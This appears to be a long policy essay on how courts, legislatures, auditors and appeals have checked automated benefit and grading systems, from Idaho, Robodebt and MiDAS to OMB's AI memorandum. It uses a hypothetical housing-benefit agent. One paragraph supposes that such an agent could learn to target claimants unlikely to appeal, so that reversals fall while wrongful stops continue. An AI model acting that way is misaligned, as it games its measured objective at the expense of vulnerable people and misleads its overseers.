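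By then the court had appointed a special master, an independent expert who oversees the work and reports to the judge. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare published its final recommendation for a new assessment in February 2026 and information about a pilot in October. Nearly 15 years after the case began, Idaho has still not finished the replacement.

### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using a scoring tool called RUGs to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled and older people on Medicaid. Nearly half of them lost a large share of their hours. Officials defended the tool as "much more objective" than human assessors, whom they accused of favouritism. Pi and colleagues recount that legal aid lawyers and people who had lost care took the state to court.

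The state offered adjustments to individual plaintiffs but resisted an audit or any change for everyone else. It also argued that people had to go through its own appeals before going to court, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument. When the lawyers obtained details of the algorithm, they found that it failed to account for some medical conditions. A federal court then ruled that the state had violated due process, and a state court invalidated the algorithm in a separate case.

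Arkansas replaced the tool with another, called ARIA, in 2019. The lawyers continued their challenge, and in a 2023 settlement the state agreed to pay damages and to explain future reductions in detail.

### Four days in August 2020

When the UK cancelled school exams during the pandemic, teachers in England recommended a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. To keep national results close to those of earlier years, Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to work out final grades, largely from these rankings and each school's past results. A strong student could therefore get a lower grade than her teachers had recommended because earlier students at her school had done badly.

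The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which decide who gets into university, and it hit students at state schools hardest. After results came out on 13 August, students protested in the streets and lawyers threatened to sue. On 17 August the government agreed to use the teachers' grades instead.

### South Africa's online grant

In 2020, South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with almost no income. Under rules introduced in 2022, people could apply only online, and automated checks of bank accounts and government databases decided whether they qualified. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes that the number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million. The checks could treat any bank deposit as income, even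 a temporary loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the rules unconstitutional. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, and gradually raise the grant and the income limit in line with the cost of living.

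The government appealed, and Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that its lawyers defended the checks before the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. The Treasury said that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. Another lawyer for the state warned that replacing automation with human decisions in a system with about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". The judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone couldn't get help at a government office.

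The state's lawyers acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the challengers put the error rate of the database checks at 33% and the rejection rate for appeals at 99%. If both figures are right, appeals correct very few of the mistakes.

The appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

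### Two Dutch cases

SyRI combined data from many Dutch government bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups sued in 2018, and the FNV trade union joined them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that the state could look for fraud, but the state had disclosed so little about the risk model that they could not check how the system worked. The government stopped using SyRI and didn't appeal. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader law on sharing data, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

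Courts were much less helpful in the childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered families to repay childcare benefits, using an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Parents who sued often lost, because the highest administrative court upheld the authority's harsh reading of the law until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept up the pressure, and a parliamentary inquiry followed. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

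### Results, time and cost

| Case | What changed | What did not change | Time | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | The court restored people's budgets and ruled against the formula | The state has no finished replacement, so the new objective is unsettled | Almost 15 years so far | The state, for restored support and over $515,000 in legal fees; the ACLU's lawyers, for years of monitoring |
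| Arkansas | The state replaced the formula, paid damages and promised explanations | A scoring tool still sets hours of care | 7 years | People who went without care, then the state |
| A-levels | The government restored grades, dropped the algorithm and gave up its objective for that year | Ofqual brought grades back to pre-pandemic standards in 2023 | 4 days | Universities that had to find extra places; students who had already lost theirs |
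| South Africa | The High Court ruled against several rules, subject to appeal | Applications are still online and the bank checks continue | Over 3 years so far | Applicants whom the checks wrongly exclude |
| SyRI | The government stopped the whole system | Finding fraud by combining data remained a government aim | About 2 years | The groups that brought the case, in money and time |
| Childcare benefits | The authority abandoned the algorithm, and the state began compensating families | Many families waited years for compensation | About 8 years | Families first, then taxpayers |

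The two fee awards against Idaho came to about 3% of the $16 million in support that the ACLU expected the 2014 order to restore. The settlement left each side to pay its own costs for routine monitoring, so every year of delay meant more unpaid work for the ACLU's lawyers. In 2025 Judge Winmill ordered the state to pay the ACLU's monitoring costs for one year, partly to give it a reason to move faster.

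### Why the students won in days

Students across England lost grades on the same morning and knew which regulator was responsible. Parents, teachers and newspapers supported them, and universities were about to fill their places. The government could also replace the results with grades that teachers had already submitted. Pi and colleagues describe three other disputes that ended within the year under similar conditions. In one, Stanford's hospital dropped an algorithm that had left frontline doctors out of the first round of Covid vaccinations, and returned to human decisions within days.

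Idaho's participants were a small group whom most voters never met. The state had no other formula that the court would accept, needed an outside supplier, and had to satisfy the federal government, which helps pay for Medicaid. The protection participants had won may also have made the delay easier to tolerate. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says they will keep their highest budget since July 2011 until the new system is ready.

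The students wanted the government to withdraw an algorithm, while Idaho's participants needed it to build a new one. The ACLU took just over two years to stop the cuts for everyone in the programme, then almost three more to defeat the formula in court and settle the case. Work on the replacement has continued for nearly ten years since. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat enforcing a victory as a separate stage of a campaign. They found that clear proof of harm matters most at the start of a dispute, and that the power to enforce a result becomes most important after a win.

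An AI agent could make quick victories rarer. The lawyers in Idaho could trace a cut to particular lines in a spreadsheet, but an agent might reach the same decision by a different route for each person. The housing office might also dismiss its caseworkers once the agent is running, and could then truthfully tell a judge that switching the agent off would leave nobody to pay the rent. South Africa's lawyers have already made a version of this argument about a much simpler system. If an office keeps enough trained caseworkers to take over, a court, or a minister facing a protest, can realistically stop the agent.

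### Stopping a system and writing a better objective

Critics object that lawsuits stop systems but seldom produce better objectives. The record is consistent with this: the system was abandoned in 16 of the 43 disputes and repaired in only five. Idaho's old tool is counted among the 16, although it was still in use when the court found the state in contempt.

Judges decide whether a government has broken the law, which is a narrower question than what the government should aim for. If a tenants' union sued over the instruction to maximise recovered overpayments, a judge might rule that the office had ignored people's legal right to benefit. She would be unlikely to decide whether wrongly stopping someone's benefit should count as much as a successful recovery or four times as much. The office could then reword the instruction and carry on. Similarly, Idaho could satisfy due process with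 a reliable formula and a clear letter, but some people might still get less care than they think they need.

Long supervision doesn't suit courts either. After more than 13 years on the case, Judge Winmill wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" that aim to reform whole departments.

Supporters can reply that a court victory gives people new bargaining power. The ACLU of Idaho announced that the settlement with Idaho required the state to work with participants on the new system and regularly check the accuracy of its budget model. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities reported that disabled adults and parents would rate three candidate assessments and choose the best, and that the court required their active participation at every step of building the new budget system. Participants also listed their expectations for the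 special master, including a tour of the state to hear from neglected communities. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), before the court appointed her, she agreed to meet those expectations.

This is also invited participation, but the state can't simply end it the way Amsterdam abolished its Participation Council. That is a good answer to the charge of participation-washing. But disabled people in Idaho got this role only after years of litigation that few groups could sustain.

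Courts can sometimes rewrite a rule. South Africa's High Court said that gifts and one-off payments should not count as income, and it set a direction for the size of the grant. Its ruling came much closer to the objective than those in Idaho and Arkansas had. But higher payments would cost the government more, and the Treasury's lawyer argued on appeal that the judge had given too little weight to the separation of powers.

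The case has also delayed a policy that might help the same people. South Africa's social development department has planned a permanent system of income support to replace the grant. Its deputy minister told parliament in November 2026 that the Treasury had insisted on waiting for the judgment before taking the plan further. The department still hopes to send the plan to the cabinet by the end of March 2027. It would then need legislation and permanent funding in the national budget.

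## The case for legislatures, public rulemaking and independent auditors

Some lawyers and political theorists think disputes over an AI agent's objective belong in parliament from the start, not after years in court. They argue that an instruction such as "maximise recovered overpayments" is public policy, just as a tax rate is, so elected representatives should debate it in the open, vote on it and answer for it at the next election. A tenant who objects would then know who chose the instruction and could vote against them, whereas she has no vote on the office's contractor or on a judge.

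Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that the public can reject a system even if it works well, because people doubt that whoever wrote its rules had the right to do so. He wants institutions that people already recognise as authoritative to set those rules, and successful challenges to correct the rule as well as the individual decision.

### When an instruction works as a rule

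Legislatures can't vote on every threshold, so they leave much of the detail to government agencies. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out a procedure for making rules, called notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, answers the significant ones and explains its final choice. A court can strike the rule down if the agency skipped a step or ignored an important objection.

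A manager who sets a threshold for 200,000 claims is writing a rule, unlike a caseworker who applies one to a single claim. If the housing office issued a regulation to stop payments whenever an overpayment is more likely than not, it would expect to consult the public. Entering 0.5 in a settings file has the same effect on tenants. Citron made this argument in 2008 about Colorado's benefit software, into which programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger added that agencies tend to treat buying software as an ordinary purchase, so a supplier can end up making policy without any public process.

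An Arkansas state judge accepted a version of the argument in 2018, throwing out the formula for home care hours because officials had not given the public proper notice that an algorithm would replace nurses' discretion. The formula was a scoring tool, but an agent's instructions would raise the same issue. The ruling left the state free to adopt the same formula again after giving proper notice.

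American federal law has a large gap because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts rules about benefits, grants, loans and contracts from notice and comment. The health department had voluntarily used notice and comment for such rules since 1971, but ended that policy in 2025. Some programmes have their own laws that still require it. An agency can also argue that an instruction about whom to investigate is internal guidance, which needs no consultation. That argument is weak if the agent itself stops payments, and stronger if it only picks files for a caseworker to read.

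### Sorting policy from maintenance

Nobody wants a public consultation on every software fix. The housing office would have to sort its changes, perhaps like this:

| Change to the agent | Policy or maintenance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 | Policy | The office accepts more wrong stops in return for more money |
| Stop the agent from reading weekly wages as monthly wages | Maintenance | The fix brings decisions into line with the existing rule |
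| Demand six months of bank statements instead of three | Policy | Some tenants with valid claims will give up |
| Check claims from one district first | Policy | Residents of that district bear more of the burden |
| Install the supplier's new model | Unknown | The office has to test what the model does |

The number of people affected is a poor guide to whether a change alters policy. Correcting the wage error might change thousands of decisions, but the rule on income stays the same. Demanding more bank statements does involve a policy choice, even though it looks like paperwork, because somebody has decided that catching more overpayments is worth losing some honest claimants.

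A US federal definition helps with the doubtful cases. The White House budget office, OMB, calls an update to an AI system a "significant modification" if it changes the system's purpose or alters its impact enough to make earlier tests or documents misleading. Under OMB's rules, the agency then reassesses the system internally but doesn't have to consult the public.

### An agent that changes every week

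Suppose the supplier updates the model every week and managers keep editing the instructions. A federal rule often takes a year or more to pass through notice and comment, and the comment period may draw many AI-written submissions. If every edit had to go through that process, the office would have to keep using an agent it knew was faulty. Exempting all edits would let the office change its policy a little each week without telling anyone, a danger that Calo and Citron warned about and that Abiri describes as rulemaking by model iteration.

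One solution is to set the limits in public and let engineers make any change that stays within them. After taking comments, the minister would publish the agent's objective, its threshold and the highest acceptable rate of wrong stops. The office would keep a set of 2,000 past claims whose correct outcomes it had established, and test each new version on them before using it.

The present agent wrongly stops 2% of all claims, which would be about 40 of the 2,000 test claims. If a new version wrongly stopped 60, that would mean 6,000 tenants a year instead of 4,000, and the office should have to hold the update back. Small changes are harder to catch. If each weekly version wrongly stopped one more test claim than the last, no single update would look alarming, but after 52 weeks the agent would wrongly stop 92 test claims, equivalent to 9,200 tenants a year. The office should therefore compare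 each version with the one the public commented on, not with last week's. An outside auditor should hold the test claims so that nobody can tune the agent to them.

All of this depends on agencies keeping old versions of an agent's instructions. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells agencies that using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record, and that they may destroy some "intermediary" records once a later record exists. If an agency treated superseded instructions as intermediary records and destroyed them, an auditor might be unable to find out what the agent had been told to do at the time of an earlier decision.

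### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, still governs American federal agencies' use of AI and covers systems like the housing agent. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that systems for deciding benefit eligibility or detecting fraud against government services are high-impact.

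An agency with a high-impact system has to test it before use, assess its likely effects, have someone in the agency who didn't develop it review the assessment, and monitor it for harm once it is in use. The agency must give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". It must also let the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use that feedback in its decisions about the system. A comment form could be enough, and the agency doesn't have to reply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, so the tax agency's fraud pilot may not have to meet these requirements yet.

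Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with the memorandum or switch their systems off. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to development. The State Department retired one pilot but published nothing about how to appeal decisions involving its other two high-impact systems. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department stopped classifying some systems as high-impact, and Homeland Security and Justice posted no update. The memorandum led agencies to withdraw systems, but they did so in response to a deadline rather than to complaints from the people affected.

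Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 in the 2025 inventory. Over 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether an agency lacks the safeguards or just failed to list them.

#### The way out

Much depends on the words "principal basis". Agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they weren't, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. One was the health department's agentic system for sorting information about children whom border officials have separated from their parents. The department classed the system as affecting safety in 2024. A year later, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, it reasoned that the system only extracts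 facts from notices and is not a principal basis for any decision. The housing office could describe its agent's summaries in the same way.

In August 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, gave agencies a further argument by advising that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). OPM was writing about hiring, but a benefit office could use the same argument. An official with eight minutes per file couldn't meet that standard, but her own office would judge whether she had. Staff cuts make such reviews even less likely. An Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of the cuts, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

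Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to establish whether an AI system is part of the decision-making process. This test would cover the housing agent whether or not an official signed the file.

Chief AI officers can also waive the safeguards. Under M-25-21, they must justify each waiver in writing for a specific system, and the agency must publish a summary. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement in its own AI directive, even a ban, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a rule with a built-in way to turn it off is not a rule.

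The memorandum's history shows that public comments may secure little. OMB received 208 written submissions on the draft of its predecessor and responded to them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024). About a year later, a new administration replaced that memorandum and dropped the duty to notify people. Voters had removed the officials responsible for the old policy, as they should be able to under the theory of electoral control, but few can have chosen a president because of AI notices.

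### Canada's questionnaire and American city councils

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued it for federal systems that make or support decisions about people. Before launching a system, a department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the possible harm. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. At levels three and four, a human must make the final decision. Departments must publish the assessment and tell people how to challenge a decision.

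Precautions also lower the score. A system with 55% of the possible risk points is at level three. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the system's risk score falls by 15%, and it drops to level two, where it can decide without a human. That gives officials a reason to add safeguards, but they answer the questions themselves, and their answers don't show whether the system's objective is a good one.

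There is little public evidence that the assessment has stopped a system. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, counted 303 automated tools in Canada's federal government. Departments had published fewer than 20 assessments by then, though some of the tools probably fell outside the directive. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) think Canada should add a public comment period and make agencies respond substantively to the comments before using AI for sensitive purposes.

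More than 20 American cities and counties go further than either national government by letting elected councillors decide whether the police or another department may acquire a surveillance technology. Under their surveillance ordinances, the department must publish a report on the technology's effects and a policy for its use before the councillors vote in public. Oakland, California, also has a citizens' privacy commission that reviews each proposal first.

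San Diego adopted its ordinance in 2022, after residents learned that police were using footage from cameras in the city's streetlights. The council had approved the lights in 2016 to save energy, and residents found out about the cameras only in 2019. In 2023 the city's privacy board advised against a new police plan for streetlight cameras and number-plate readers, but the council approved it anyway. Oakland's council amended its ordinance in 2021 to ban predictive policing software. A council can therefore stop a whole class of system, but whether it does depends on the councillors.

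Councillors also need to know what they are voting on. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, examined Seattle's ordinance and found that city employees sometimes didn't recognise that a technology on the list relied on algorithms.

### What German judges left to parliament

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled that some of these choices must be in the law itself. Police in the state of Hesse used software from the American company Palantir to link records from different databases and find connections between people. The software was not an AI agent. Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws allowing such analysis, and the GFF, a civil rights group, helped journalists, lawyers and activists challenge the laws.

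In February 2023 the court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace its own. The judges accepted that police may analyse data automatically, but found that the laws barely limited which data police could use or which methods they could apply, and let them start before there was a sufficiently specific danger. How deeply the analysis intrudes depends on both the data and the methods. Linking records can reveal far more about someone than any single record does, and the files include witnesses and victims as well as suspects.

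The court therefore required the legislature to set stricter limits on more intrusive uses of the software. If the law permits almost any data and any method, the police may use the software only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, against an identifiable danger. If the law restricts the data and methods enough, the police can have more freedom about when to use the software. The legislature may leave technical details to officials, but must make sure that they publish those details as general rules. The court singled out self-learning systems as a particular risk.

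Under this reasoning, parliament would decide which records the housing agent may search and how strong a suspicion it needs before stopping someone's rent. Managers could set the remaining rules in public. But the ruling is based on German privacy law, and it would not stop a parliament from choosing to maximise recovered money. Hesse passed a more detailed law in the summer of 2023, and its police kept the software.

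### What auditors and ombudsmen can demand

A law is of little use if nobody checks whether government offices follow it. Audit offices can usually demand a public body's documents and data without waiting for a complaint. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government, can typically demand evidence too, and complaining is free. Neither can normally order a change, so they publish findings and recommendations and rely on parliament and the press to add pressure.

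For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms, none of them AI agents, against a standard list of requirements on governance, data, privacy and security. Six failed. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that forecasts where crimes will happen. A member of the public could not have discovered this from a single decision, and the auditors didn't need a court case to get the evidence.

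Auditors often can't question the objective itself. The UK's National Audit Act 1983 lets the national auditor examine whether a department spends money economically, efficiently and effectively, but not question the merits of its policy objectives. The auditor could report that the housing agent wrongly stops 4,000 payments a year and recovers less than managers hoped, but not conclude that the office should care more about tenants. Members of parliament could still use the auditor's figure in debating that question.

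Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated debts with a fixed formula, shows how an investigation can go wrong. In 2017 the ombudsman investigated the scheme and recommended clearer letters and better support, but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. The government continued the scheme until late 2019, when it faced defeat in court. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman.

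Agencies can also ignore auditors. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, checked OMB's AI guidance against ten known challenges and recommended two improvements, but OMB sent no comments.

### Who can invoke each instrument

Gaikwad and colleagues propose comparing these instruments by asking who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the harm. They also distinguish an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's policy on AI, for example, directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but adds that nobody can enforce that duty against the state.

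| Instrument | Who can set it in motion | What they can get | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US notice and comment | Anyone can comment; people whom the rule harms can sue | A reasoned answer, or a court order against the rule | The agency, through a new rule, or Congress |
| M-25-21 | Federal officials; individuals only through the agency's own channels | A human review, or a chance to give feedback | OMB |
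| Canada's directive | The department and the Treasury Board | A published assessment and information about appeals | The Treasury Board |
| Oakland's ordinance | The city; anyone can speak at the hearing or sue over a breach | A council vote, or a court order | The council |
| German constitutional review | People whom the law directly affects | A ruling that narrows or removes the law | Parliament only by amending the constitution, within limits |
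| Ombudsman | Someone who believes an agency treated her unfairly | An investigation and a recommendation | Parliament |
| Audit office | The auditors | Published findings | Parliament |

A tenant can start few of these processes herself, and those she can start seldom let her challenge the agent's objective. Notice and comment might help her most, because she can object to the instruction before the agent stops her rent assistance, and the office has to respond. But that works only where the law treats the instruction as a rule.

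Gaikwad and colleagues also found a trade-off between speed and permanence. Presidents and governors can quickly create inventories, which tend to survive a change of government. They can create rights to notice or appeal just as quickly, but their successors can withdraw those rights. Statutory rights take longer to win and last longer, although legislators can delay them, as the EU recently did by postponing its rules for high-risk AI.

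### Small groups and large majorities

Claimants have good reason to distrust majorities. If they are 3% of voters, a party can lose all their votes and still win the election by promising to crack down on benefit fraud. After a court stopped SyRI, Dutch parliamentarians approved a data-sharing law that critics called "Super SyRI". In March 2024 San Francisco's voters weakened a surveillance ordinance that the city's elected board had passed in 2019. The change lets police try out new surveillance technology for a year before the board approves a policy for it.

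Small groups may be absent when officials draft the rules. One member of North Carolina's AI council told Gaikwad and colleagues that "the big gap is the average North Carolinian", and another heard more from vendors than from constituents. The state's laws reflect which harms attract attention. Someone depicted in an AI-generated sexual picture can sue for damages and have the picture destroyed, but a claimant who loses benefits because of the state's own AI has only the ordinary appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that it is easier to pass laws against harms with an obvious villain, which a benefit agency doesn't appear to be.

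In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that courts should mostly leave policy to elected bodies, but step in when the political process shuts a minority out. Germany's judges similarly set limits and let parliament write the law within them. For the housing agent, a court could set a maximum rate of wrong stops, and parliament could choose the objective.

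Parliament could also make the agent's legal authority expire each year unless members voted to renew it. Before each vote, an auditor would report how many tenants the agent had wrongly cut off. Claimants wouldn't need to win a majority to force a debate, because the vote would happen every year. Members could still renew the authority after seeing the 4,000 wrong cut-offs, but their votes would be publicly recorded.

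## Do individual challenges change what an agent is told to pursue?

A tenant who has lost her housing benefit can't wait for parliament to debate the agent's objective, so she appeals. Defenders of appeals think she may help to change the objective even if she asks only for her own benefit back. Each reversal takes up the office's time and leaves a record of what went wrong. After enough reversals, managers should find it easier to fix the agent than to keep losing appeals.

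Critics answer that an office can pay the people who complain and carry on as before. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished people who go to court once from organisations that go repeatedly. The tenant wants her rent money, but the office cares more about the rule, because it will apply the same rule to next year's claims. It therefore has good reason to settle cases it would probably lose and fight those that might set a helpful precedent. Jerry Mashaw, who studied American disability benefits, argued in the 1970s that appeals are a poor form of quality control, because the people who appeal are not a fair sample of those whose cases officials get wrong.

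The best evidence comes from simpler automated systems and from human decisions, not from AI agents.

### 240 tenants out of 4,000

Suppose 10% of the housing office's 4,000 wronged tenants appeal, as before, but only 60% of those appeals succeed. Then 240 people get their benefit back and 3,760 don't. If those 240 reversals cost the office enough, it might still change its agent.

The earlier threshold formula can test this, with C, the office's own expected cost of a wrong stop, in place of the harm to the tenant. If R is the sum the office recovers from a correct stop, the office gains by stopping a claim when p, the chance of an overpayment, is high enough that

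p > C / (R + C).

Suppose R is £2,000 and each reversal costs the office £500. Then C is 10% × 60% × £500, or £30, and the threshold is about 1.5%. An office that cared only about money could stop the rent of someone who had a 98% chance of being in the right.

| What follows a wrong stop | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody appeals | £0 | 0% |
| 10% appeal, 60% of them win, and each reversal costs £500 | £30 | 1.5% |
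| Everyone appeals and wins, at £500 each | £500 | 20% |
| Every wrong stop costs the office £1,000 | £1,000 | 33% |

Even perfect appeals would raise the threshold only to 20%. To reach 33% at the present rates of appeal and success, each reversal would have to cost the office nearly £17,000. Class-wide relief, in which one case wins a remedy for everyone in the same position, could reach 33% more easily. If the office had a 50% chance of having to pay £2,000 to every tenant it had wronged, C would be £1,000.

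The model assumes that a wrong stop brings in nothing, which makes the office look better than it should. If the tenant never appeals, the office keeps her money, and an agent told to maximise recoveries counts the stop as a success. Suppose a wrong stop also brings in £2,000, and the office returns it only to the 6% who appeal and win. The average wrong stop then earns the office £1,880 and costs it £30, so the office profits from stopping a claim whatever the value of p.

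In other ways the model is too cynical. Managers may want to get decisions right, or fear bad press. They may also fail to count costs at all. According to the Empire Justice Center, a New York advocacy group, an official audit estimated that the US Social Security Administration spent about $4.6 million trying to recover small overpayments worth about $2.6 million. An agency that ignores its own collection costs may ignore the cost of appeals too, especially if another department pays for the hearings.

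The model also uses one value of C for everybody, although some people are much more likely to appeal than others. Among tenants with an advocate, half might appeal and 80% of those might win, which makes C £200 and the threshold about 9%. For tenants who never appeal, the threshold is zero. If engineers trained an agent to recover money and avoid reversals, it could learn to stop the benefits of people who don't appeal, without being told to. The reversal rate would then fall, which the office might mistake for an improvement.

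### How Robodebt survived its defeats

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the strongest evidence for the critics. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared people's benefit records with tax office records of their annual income. Where the two didn't match and the person gave no better information, the department averaged the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 between July and December, then stops work and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the department calculates that it overpaid her by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, and demands A$2,600 that she doesn't owe. The method was unlikely to be accurate for students and for people without standard full-time hours, according to an article in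 Austaxpolicy.

Officials had several warnings. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation the department was responsible for. The same year, an internal analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the figure staff calculated by hand. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them.

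People appealed and won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt. He ruled the same way in four more decisions. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier or changed the scheme, but did neither.

The tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions on social security, but an appeal would have made the argument public. The royal commission found that not appealing had "shielded" the Department of Social Services from bad publicity, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the later minister cited the commission's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal had found averaging wrong, though each claimant could see only her own case.

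The manager in charge of appeals never read the March 2017 decision. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that she said her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year. That would have been about 33 decisions each. Her branch had summarised the important ones, though, and the department's chief lawyer had a summary of Carney's first decision by May 2017. When a new head of the department saw another of his decisions in 2018 and asked, "Did we make an error?", the chief lawyer told her that they had not.

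### The case that ended it

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it within five days. The commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. The department's head also used the lawsuit to protect the scheme, persuading the ombudsman to cut a section on legality from a draft report by arguing that it might influence the court.

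Deanna Amato sued that June. The government tried to avoid a ruling in her case too, but it had taken her tax refund to pay the supposed debt, so she could still claim interest on the refund. Masterton's case had prompted the department to consult outside lawyers, who advised that she had good prospects of winning. Their advice led to an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, in September. In October another lawyer advised that the government had no arguable defence against Amato. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging, and later that month it agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid. It closed the scheme in June 2020.

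Robodebt therefore did end because of individual challenges, which supports the defenders. But ending it took a public court case that threatened hundreds of thousands of other debts, and the end came more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision. By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. Most of them got their money back through class-wide relief. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recounts that the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all averaged debts to zero.

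The court case ended the use of averaging, but the government was slower to give up its aim of saving money on benefits. According to the department's head, the minister responded to the legal opinion by saying they would "double down" and look for other data to identify debts. The minister's account differed, but the commission thought he had probably used the phrase to mean that the government would recover debts in other ways and admit no error.

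### Michigan's 93% error rate

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, software that began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. MiDAS compared people's claims with their employers' records and sometimes spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. It then sent an online questionnaire, which included a question about whether the person had deliberately given false information. Many people never saw it because they had stopped using their online accounts. If they didn't answer within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the sum in dispute. The state could then take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

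People in Michigan had a right to appeal, but many missed the 30-day deadline because they learned of the decision only when the money disappeared. The system they needed to challenge therefore partly determined how many of them appealed.

A group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automated decisions that summer. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 93%. Once it had reviewed all the cases, it had found no fraud in 85% of the fully automated decisions and 44% of those involving staff. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate but still left it high. These are error rates for fraud findings rather than for debts, because some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may have been overpaid by honest mistake.

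The state refunded about $21 million. In a separate class action, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million. That settlement equals $500 for each of the roughly 40,000 fully automated findings, about a quarter of what the invented office recovers from one correct stop. The payment came seven years after the agency had stopped the practice, so it can't have caused the change, though it may have made other agencies more careful. Michigan's legislature also changed the law so that an employee must examine the facts before the agency finds fraud.

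### Appeals that changed a rule

Robodebt and MiDAS are famous because so much went wrong. If an office quietly corrects its rule after losing three appeals about family loans, there is no royal commission to draw attention to the change. A fair test therefore has to include cases in which appeals worked, and there are some good examples.

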